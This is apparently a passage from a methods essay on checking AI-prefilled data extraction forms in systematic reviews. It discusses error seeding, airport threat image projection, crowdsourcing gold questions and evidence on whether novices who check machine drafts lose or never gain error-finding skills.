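*Software Quality* credits error seeding to Harlan Mills of IBM, who described it in a 1972 technical report. One member of a test team inserts known faults into a program, and the others look for as many faults as they can.

An exercise in *Fault Seeding and Mutation Adequacy* shows why it matters to remove planted faults after a test. Testers find 73 of 100 planted faults and 219 original ones, which suggests 300 original faults in all. That leaves 81 original faults and 27 planted ones in the program. If the team forgot to remove the planted faults, they would make up a quarter of the 108 remaining.

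*Seeding/Tagging Estimation of Software Errors*, an early theoretical paper, starts from "the rash assumption that basically the process works" and leaves testing that assumption to a later experiment. It also assumes that nobody introduces new errors while fixing old ones, which is as doubtful for extraction forms as for software.

### Projected weapons in airport X-rays

Airports have much more data. Threat image projection adds a stored X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb to the image of a passenger's bag. When the screener presses a button to report a threat, the system immediately shows whether it was projected. If it was, she examines the bag again without it.

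In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2025) analysed 1.2 million projections shown to 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. The system projected a threat image onto 2.9% of bags, and the screeners knew that it was measuring them. Their scores predicted their results in covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through the checkpoint. A screener whose score was one standard deviation higher had nearly 50% higher odds of finding the real item. Screeners found 79% of the real items, a smaller share than of the projected ones.

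If extraction forms behave similarly, seeding is better for comparing two form designs or checking methods than for finding the exact number of errors left.

Part of the gap may arise because projected threats can look artificial or land in easy bags. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2025) tested this with 83 professional screeners in *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening*. In about one image in six, the threat lay at an odd angle to its surroundings, which made it easier to spot. Without such images, the airport's detection rate would have been only about one percentage point lower. Leaving out simple bags lowered the rate by about ten points. This suggests that, for a review team, the choice of fields matters more than making the planted errors look completely natural. If the colleague plants most of her errors in sample sizes that also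 appear in the abstract, she will overestimate the catch rate. In the worked example, a true rate of 65% instead of 75% would mean 48 remaining errors instead of 30.

The airport data also show that a few dozen planted errors reveal little about one person. A test's reliability is the share of the variation in its scores that reflects real differences between people. On average, Buser and colleagues needed 125 projections per screener to reach a reliability of 0.7, which is enough for comparing groups, and 214 to reach 0.8, the minimum they recommend when the result has consequences for the individual. A team that plants 60 errors should therefore use the result to judge its procedure, not to rank its reviewers.

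### Effects on vigilance

The software records when each planted error appears, so seeding can show when attention lapses. CASRA's *Science Security* (2018), a newsletter from a Swiss centre for security research, describes a study of projected threats in which screeners' performance fell after ten minutes when their workload was high. On other monitoring tasks, performance often falls within half an hour. A review team could plant errors early and late in each session and compare the two catch rates.

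Seeding may also keep people alert, by making errors less rare and giving feedback that real work seldom provides. Schwaninger and Wales, in *One year later*, trace the idea to Broadbent, who discussed it in 1964 for people watching radar screens and inspecting factory goods. The evidence for feedback is fairly good. *An Industrial Study of the Effects of Feedback and Fault Density* followed working glass inspectors for ten months. After they began to receive faster feedback, the percentage of faults they missed fell by half. They had become better at telling faulty glass from sound glass, whereas making targets rarer mainly changes how willing people are to report one.

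It is less clear how much projected threats improve airport screening. At the airport that Buser and colleagues studied, detection of projected threats rose over the four years, perhaps because of training and experience. But the airport replaced as little as 10% of its images each year, so screeners may instead have learned to recognise them. The study had no comparison group that worked without projected threats.

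Feedback on planted errors can help checkers improve, but it can also distort the measured catch rate. A checker who learns immediately that she has found a planted error may decide that the rest of the form is clean. Buser and colleagues describe the same risk in bag screening. Giving checkers their results after each batch of articles avoids this and still lets them learn which mistakes they miss.

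### Test items in crowdsourced labelling

Companies that pay online workers to label images or text mix in "gold" questions with known answers. *Quality Control in Crowdsourcing* (2018) calls this one of the most objective ways to measure workers' performance. *A Survey on Task Assignment in Crowdsourcing* (2021) explains that the test questions must look like the others so that workers cannot anticipate them.

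That is hard to sustain. Workers begin to recognise and flag test questions when a company reuses a small pool of them, according to *The Challenge of Variable Effort Crowdsourcing and How Visible Gold Can Help* (2021). The paper also cites a rule of thumb that the number of test questions should be the square root of the number of labels a worker provides. For one checker with 3,000 values, that is about 55, close to the 60 in the example.

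The same paper found that openly marked test questions improved the quality of work when workers received feedback on them. A review team could use marked questions with feedback in training, then plant hidden errors in the real forms to see whether the training had worked.

### The 2025 planted-error study

A review team can base its planted errors on those that Stewart-Evans and colleagues used for *Expediting data extraction using a large language model (LLM)*, although the checker in that study was a language model (Claude 3.5 Sonnet, since superseded) rather than a person. The table breaks the errors down by type, and its last column gives a similar error to plant in a form about clinical trials.

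| Planted error | Wrong entries | Entries caught | Similar error on a trial form |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changed publication dates | 10 | 1 | 12 weeks of follow-up entered as 24 |
| The same type of policy objective for every source | 7 | 0 | The same outcome definition for every trial |
| Swapped columns and swapped rows | 40 | 0 | Event counts swapped between drug and placebo |
| Unrelated passages | 4 | 1 | A result from a different article |

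The list is a good starting point because it covers several kinds of machine error. A changed date is an isolated slip, a repeated objective is a systematic error, and a swap puts genuine data in the wrong place. But the researchers planted no omissions and didn't grade the errors by severity. For a human checker, swapping two numbers within a trial would be a fairer test than swapping whole rows.

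The study also shows that a team must decide beforehand what counts as one error. Its abstract reports that checkers detected two of 39 errors, while the detailed results describe about 60 wrong entries, because a single swap affects many cells. Counting each swap as one error makes more sense, since a checker who notices one misplaced value will probably correct the others from the same swap.

Before planting errors, the researchers had the model check the original table. It proposed 53 changes, of which they thought 12 might be useful. A checker that flags sound data this often may still miss most planted errors, so a team should measure both false alarms and the catch rate. If the checkers are people, the forms without planted errors would have to come from different articles than the seeded forms, or the checkers would remember them.

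No review team seems to have published a test of how many seeded errors its own human checkers catch. Such a test could have been overlooked in a review's appendix, but teams also have little incentive to publish one, since a low catch rate would cast doubt on their results.

### Objections to seeding a real review

The most serious objection is that planted errors could end up in the published data. Restoring the original values from the sealed list should prevent this, but a planted value can affect other fields. If a checker accepts a false group size of 150 and uses it to calculate a percentage, restoring the true value of 100 leaves the percentage wrong. The colleague should review everything the checker changed in the seeded studies, and the software should recalculate all derived values. A team that finds the risk unacceptable can instead seed a copy of some finished forms and give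 it to checkers who haven't seen them, though the checkers may be more careful if they know it is a test.

Secretly testing colleagues also treats them poorly and could make them less willing to report their own mistakes. Before the review begins, the team can tell everyone that some forms will contain planted errors, without saying which ones, and that it will report results only for the group. Airport screeners also know about projected threats, but for them a low score can mean compulsory retraining, and some airports attach rewards or penalties to the scores. People who expect planted errors will probably look harder, so a catch rate measured while the team knows it is being tested may be too high for the same team's next review.

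Checkers may also learn to recognise planted errors. If the colleague planting them always swaps two digits, or always changes the primary outcome, checkers will soon learn to look for those errors. Using real machine errors collected from many reviews gives more variety, and using each one only once prevents checkers from recognising it.

Planting also makes errors more common than usual. In the worked example, 60 planted errors raise the error rate from 4% to 6%, which may not matter much. If the machine got only 1% of values wrong, they would raise the rate to 3%. People in the search experiments missed fewer targets when targets were more common, so the audit would overstate how well people check that machine's output in normal work. To avoid this, a team can plant fewer errors at a time and spread them over several reviews, or it can plant errors permanently, as airports do, so that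 the catch rate it measures is the one in normal work.

### Repeat extraction and activity logs

A team that doesn't want to plant errors can have someone extract a random sample again without seeing the checked forms. *Measuring and controlling medical record abstraction (MRA) error rates* (Garza, Williams and colleagues, 2022) describes this approach in a study of newborns with opioid withdrawal. Staff at each hospital copied data from medical records into a form, and a colleague independently repeated the work for 215 records. The two versions differed in 2,394 places, but the original entry was wrong in only 573 of them. Those errors made up about 3% of the filled fields. The error rate fell by about half a percentage point with each round of checks, perhaps because staff discussed their mistakes after each one.

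Extracting a sample of values again measures the real errors, and it also gives the catch rate if the team has kept the machine's original values. But it takes far more work than planting errors. To find 60 machine errors at an error rate of 4%, someone would have to extract 1,500 values again, which takes 50 hours at two minutes each. At an error rate of 1%, it would take 200 hours. Extracting 60 fields to plant errors in them takes two hours.

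*Seeding/Tagging Estimation of Software Errors* describes an option that takes less work, in which two people separately look for errors in the same material. If one finds 20, the other finds 25 and five are on both lists, the estimated total is 20 × 25/5 = 100 errors. On a pre-filled form, this estimate will usually be too low, because both checkers tend to find the obvious errors and miss the plausible ones, which makes their lists overlap too much.

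Activity logs take even less work, because the software can record every click without adding anything to the forms. On their own, they are weak evidence of whether people are catching errors. In the emissions experiment, people spent almost exactly as long on wrong values as on right ones, so average time didn't show whether they noticed the errors. Very short times are more informative, because nobody can check a value on page 9 of a supplement in two seconds. A record of whether the checker opened the article is better, since she can't have verified a value against an article she never opened. However, many people in the CSIRO experiment opened the evidence and still accepted wrong answers.

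Logs are most useful when combined with seeding. *Quality Control in Crowdsourcing* cites research in which reference data on how people behave while working nearly doubled accuracy in some tasks. A review team could start with the 15 planted errors its checker missed. If she never opened the article for 12 of them, the team might require her to mark the supporting passage before she approves a value. If she had the right table on her screen for 12 of them, she needs clearer definitions of the fields, or a blank form instead of a machine-filled one.

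## Whether novices who start with machine drafts learn to find errors

Clearer field definitions help a checker who already has a rough idea of the likely errors. Experienced reviewers learned what can go wrong by filling in blank forms, but a student who joins a review team now may only check pre-filled ones. She may never learn where errors tend to occur, and so may miss more of them than experienced reviewers do.

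### Losing a skill and never acquiring it

*Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* distinguishes three risks, using terms from Berzin and Topol. Deskilling is losing an ability. Never-skilling is failing to develop an ability because AI does the work through which people normally acquire it. Mis-skilling is learning something false from the machine's mistakes, as when a student sees draft after draft use the count of patients assigned to treatment and concludes that reviews always use that count.

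A reviewer who has lost a skill through disuse may still remember that articles often report standard errors, and a little practice may restore the skill. A novice who never had it doesn't know what to practise. A team can detect a loss of skill by comparing a reviewer's work with her earlier work, but a novice has none, so researchers have to compare her with novices who trained in another way.

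People in other professions have the same worry. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* warns that ultrasound trainees who learn to measure only with AI may never be able to recognise its errors, though it acknowledges there is no direct evidence of deskilling in their field.

The worry that novices won't learn to find errors seems exaggerated for much of an extraction form, since anyone who can read the article can check a country or a publication date. It is more serious for fields where the reviewer has to choose between numbers, calculate one, or notice that something is missing.

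### What extraction by hand teaches

Suppose a trial assigned 81 patients to a blood-pressure drug and 81 to a placebo, and analysed the 64 in each group who completed 12 weeks. For each group, the article reports a mean with a standard error of 1.5 mmHg. The reviewers need the standard deviation, which is the standard error times √*n*, where *n* is the number of patients included in that mean. The standard deviation is therefore 1.5 × √64 = 12 mmHg. A machine that uses the right formula with the wrong *n* gets a plausible answer. The last column shows a 6 mmHg difference between the groups divided by the standard deviation, a calculation reviews use when trials measure an outcome on different scales.

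| *n* used | Patients counted | Standard deviation | Standardised effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | Analysed in one group | 12.0 | 0.50 |
| 81 | Assigned to one group | 13.5 | 0.44 |
| 128 | Analysed in both groups | 17.0 | 0.35 |

A checker who redoes the multiplication will find it correct in every row. To catch the error, she has to ask which patients the mean describes, a question she would have had to answer if she had filled in the blank field herself.

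Mistakes of this size are common in published reviews. Gøtzsche and colleagues re-extracted two trials from each of 27 meta-analyses and counted a difference of more than 0.1 in the standardised effect as an error. They found at least one such error in 63% of the meta-analyses (reported in Mathes, Klaßen and Pieper, 2017, *Frequency of data extraction errors and methods to increase data extraction quality*).

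Extractors seem to have more trouble choosing the right number than copying it. *A case study of binary outcome data extraction across three systematic reviews* compared three reviews of hip replacement that included the same eight studies, and used one review as the reference standard. According to Mathes and colleagues' summary, extractors for the other two selected different data in 8% to 42% of cases, depending on the outcome, and recorded data inaccurately in 8% to 17%.

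Extraction by hand also teaches people to notice when investigators measured an outcome but did not report it. If the methods section says that patients completed a quality-of-life questionnaire, someone filling in a blank field will look for the result, fail to find it, and perhaps ask the investigators for it. In a pre-filled form, "not reported" could mean either that the investigators left out the result or that they never measured quality of life. A novice who has never searched for a missing result may not realise that these are different, or that investigators sometimes leave out results because they are disappointing.

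Macnamara adds that noticing one oddity, such as degrees of freedom that don't fit the reported sample size, prompts a coder to look for similar ones in other articles. She doubts that a second coder who steps in only when the first coder and the AI disagree will see enough of the literature to develop this habit.

### Whether experience makes reviewers more accurate

If people learn these skills by extracting data, those who have done more of it should make fewer errors. Horton and colleagues (2010) found no such pattern. Mathes and colleagues report median error rates of 26.4% for people with minimal overall experience and 27.9% for both the moderate and substantial experience groups. The least experienced took an average of 211 minutes and the most experienced 173, although that difference could be due to chance.

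In the pilot data that Saldanha and colleagues cite in their protocol for the Data Abstraction Assistant trial, less experienced people made more errors across all types of question. They got 24% of items wrong, and numerical results had the most errors. To plan the trial, Saldanha and colleagues assumed that an experienced verifier would catch half of these errors.

The trial partly reconciles the two findings. *Does level of experience matter when abstracting data for systematic reviews?* (E, Saldanha and colleagues) analysed the forms that the trial's participants had filled in independently. People who had written at least three published reviews got 19% of items wrong and the others 21%. On outcomes and results, however, the more experienced group had about half the odds of an error (odds ratio 0.53, 95% confidence interval 0.34 to 0.82), which would reduce an error rate of 50% to about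 35%. They did slightly worse, if anything, on patients' baseline characteristics. Most errors on outcomes were omissions, which are also hard to find in a machine's draft.

Experience may help with difficult fields but make little difference on average. A smaller comparison by Tendal and colleagues, also included in Mathes and colleagues' review, is consistent with this. Pairs of experienced methodologists obtained effects within 0.1 of each other for 61% of trials, compared with 46% for pairs of PhD students. However, agreement doesn't show that either member of a pair was right.

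None of these studies tested complete beginners or people who had learned from machine drafts. Horton's least experienced group could include people who had already done up to 50 extractions, so if most of the learning happens in the first ten, the study would have missed it. Horton's participants also extracted data themselves instead of checking someone else's work for errors. In mammography, wrong suggestions misled inexperienced radiologists more than very experienced ones, but all of them had presumably learned to read mammograms largely without AI.

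Mathes and colleagues searched up to December 2016 for studies of how to train reviewers and found none. Later tests of machine help have often left novices out. All the reviewers in *Creating efficiencies in the extraction of data from randomized trials* and in the Japanese trial of o3 had substantial experience. The closest measurements of how AI affects people's own skills come from endoscopy, schools and programming.

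### Doctors, students and programmers

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied 19 doctors at four Polish centres that began using AI in late 2021 to detect bowel growths. The centres used the software on some days and not others. In colonoscopies without AI, doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, in 28.4% of procedures in the three months before the software arrived and 22.4% in the three months after (95% confidence interval for the fall, 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points).

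These doctors had an average of 27.6 years' experience, so the study concerns losing a skill rather than failing to learn it. It also does not establish that AI was responsible for the fall. The number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382 after Poland suspended its screening programme, and Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted by Science Media Centre España (2025), suggests that the extra workload could have caused the fall. Even with the AI switched on, doctors found adenomas in only 25.3% of colonoscopies, a lower rate than before AI was introduced. The patients or working conditions may have changed, although doctors who rely on AI might also look less carefully while it is on. *Augmentation or erosion?* treats such before-and-after results as a reason to investigate further.

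Students are closer to novice reviewers, and researchers can randomise them. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (Fan, 2026) summarises a trial by Bastani and colleagues (2025) with about a thousand secondary-school mathematics students. Compared with students who had no AI, those given GPT-4 scored 48% higher on practice problems but 17% lower on a later exam taken without it. A third group, whose version gave hints instead of solutions, scored 127% higher on practice problems and not detectably lower on the exam. Pre-filled extraction forms are more like the version that gave solutions, because they supply a value for the reviewer to check.

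*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) is the study closest to the question of whether novices learn to find errors. In it, 52 programmers had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with a software library that none of them had used. Half could ask an assistant based on GPT-4o, which could write correct code for both tasks. Everyone then took a quiz without AI. According to Anthropic, the group with AI averaged 50% on the quiz and the group without it averaged 67%. The AI group was not significantly faster at the tasks.

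The gap was largest on debugging questions, which asked people to find and diagnose errors in code. Shen and Tamkin think this is because the group without AI had run into more errors during the tasks and had to fix them. A novice reviewer with a nearly perfect draft would be in the same position as the group with AI, since she would see few errors and make none of her own. The breakdown by question type was exploratory, though. The quiz also came right after about half an hour of work, so it doesn't show how well people would catch errors after months of practice.

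Screen recordings showed that people used the assistant in different ways:

| Use of the assistant | People | Average time | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| It wrote all the code | 4 | 19.5 minutes | 39% |
| A few questions at first, then it wrote the code | 4 | 22 minutes | 35% |
| It repeatedly debugged or checked their code | 4 | 31 minutes | 24% |
| It wrote code, then they asked about it | 2 | 24 minutes | 86% |
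| It wrote code with explanations | 3 | 24 minutes | 68% |
| Questions about concepts only | 7 | 22 minutes | 65% |

The groups are tiny and people chose their own approach, so stronger programmers may simply have asked better questions. Self-selection also affects *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), in which people who had asked for AI help with logic puzzles later solved 3.42 items a minute unaided, compared with 3.86 for those who hadn't. It also affects *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026), a study of 10,419 competitive programmers. Signs of reliance on AI were associated with slower improvement among ordinary users, but not among those linked to the rosters of two elite contests.

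### The case for learning from drafts

A machine draft could also serve as a worked example, a full solution that a learner studies before attempting a similar problem. *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* cites research on the expertise reversal effect, in which guidance that helps beginners becomes redundant or even disruptive once they know the subject. By that argument, novices should start with drafts and stop using them as they gain expertise.

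Novices may also learn better from machine drafts than from a colleague's old forms. Inexperienced people got 24% of items wrong in the pilot for the Data Abstraction Assistant, and the old forms may contain mistakes just as often. If doing hundreds of extractions barely improves accuracy, as Horton's results suggest, novices lose little by skipping them and could spend the time on harder judgements, such as whether dropouts have biased a trial.

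Some experimental evidence suggests that using AI can help people learn. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026), students who had access to AI during a study session scored higher on a test without it than students who had studied alone. Studying without AI raised scores by about one standard deviation, and access to AI added about a quarter of that. A smaller advantage remained a week later. But students who had used AI were more likely to break the rules on the first test, which may have inflated their scores. Fan reports that the gains were concentrated among students who asked the AI to explain concepts, while those who had it generate text lost their gains once they no longer had access to it.

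The analogy with worked examples holds only if the draft shows its steps, such as how it calculated a standard deviation, and the novice reads them. Novices may also save little time, as Shen and Tamkin's programmers did, and a team under deadline may use any spare hours to check more forms.

Horton's result may also be better evidence about feedback than about the value of practice. Reviewers seldom get feedback, and people can repeat a task for years without improving if nobody corrects them. If so, novices will learn little from either blank forms or drafts unless someone tells them what they got wrong.

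### Ways to train a checker

Novices could first learn to extract data by hand. *Flight rules for clinical AI* proposes something similar for doctors: trainees' access to AI might be restricted until they have basic competence, and their unaided skill would be tested regularly afterwards. A review team could have each novice fill in blank forms for ten articles and compare them with a reliable answer key. At 2 minutes per field and 60 fields per article, filling in the forms would take 20 hours, compared with 5 hours for checking the same fields at 30 seconds each. Mathes and colleagues recommend practising on a sample of articles before the real extraction, especially for less experienced reviewers, because it could reduce errors of interpretation and selection.

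Novices can also practise on drafts with seeded errors, finding out after each article which ones they missed. This trains them on the task they will do, but only on the kinds of error the trainer thought to plant. The feedback should name each mistake and explain why it is wrong. Fan describes a trial with 329 students in which direct instructions roughly tripled the odds that students would revise their work, compared with prompts to reflect on it.

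The software could also assess the novice's own attempt. Fan describes another trial, with 968 people, in which participants practised empathic communication while an AI evaluated and guided them. They improved by about one standard deviation. Using the machine as a hidden second extractor would work in much the same way and let the novice practise on real work. An experienced colleague would still have to check some of the fields where she and the machine agree, because otherwise she would not find out about the mistakes they share.

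### A trial that could settle it

A trial could recruit students who have never extracted data and randomly assign them to extract data by hand with feedback, check machine drafts as usual, or check drafts with planted errors and get feedback. All three groups should train for the same number of hours, because if they worked through the same number of articles, the manual group would get far more practice time. Everyone would then check new pre-filled forms containing known errors, using only the article, and again three months later.

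The main outcomes should be the catch rate and the false correction rate on those forms, with separate results for wrong values and missing items. Accuracy during training would be misleading, because novices with a good draft would produce better forms than novices without one, whatever they had learned. Similarly, in Bastani's trial, the students who did worst on the exam had done better during practice than those without AI.

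If each person checks forms with 20 planted errors, individual catch rates might have a standard deviation of about 20 percentage points. An 80% chance of detecting a ten-point difference between any two groups would then require about 63 people per group, or about 190 across three groups. Someone would also have to supervise the manual group, because 25% to 35% of the people who were supposed to work without AI in Shen and Tamkin's first two pilot studies used it anyway.
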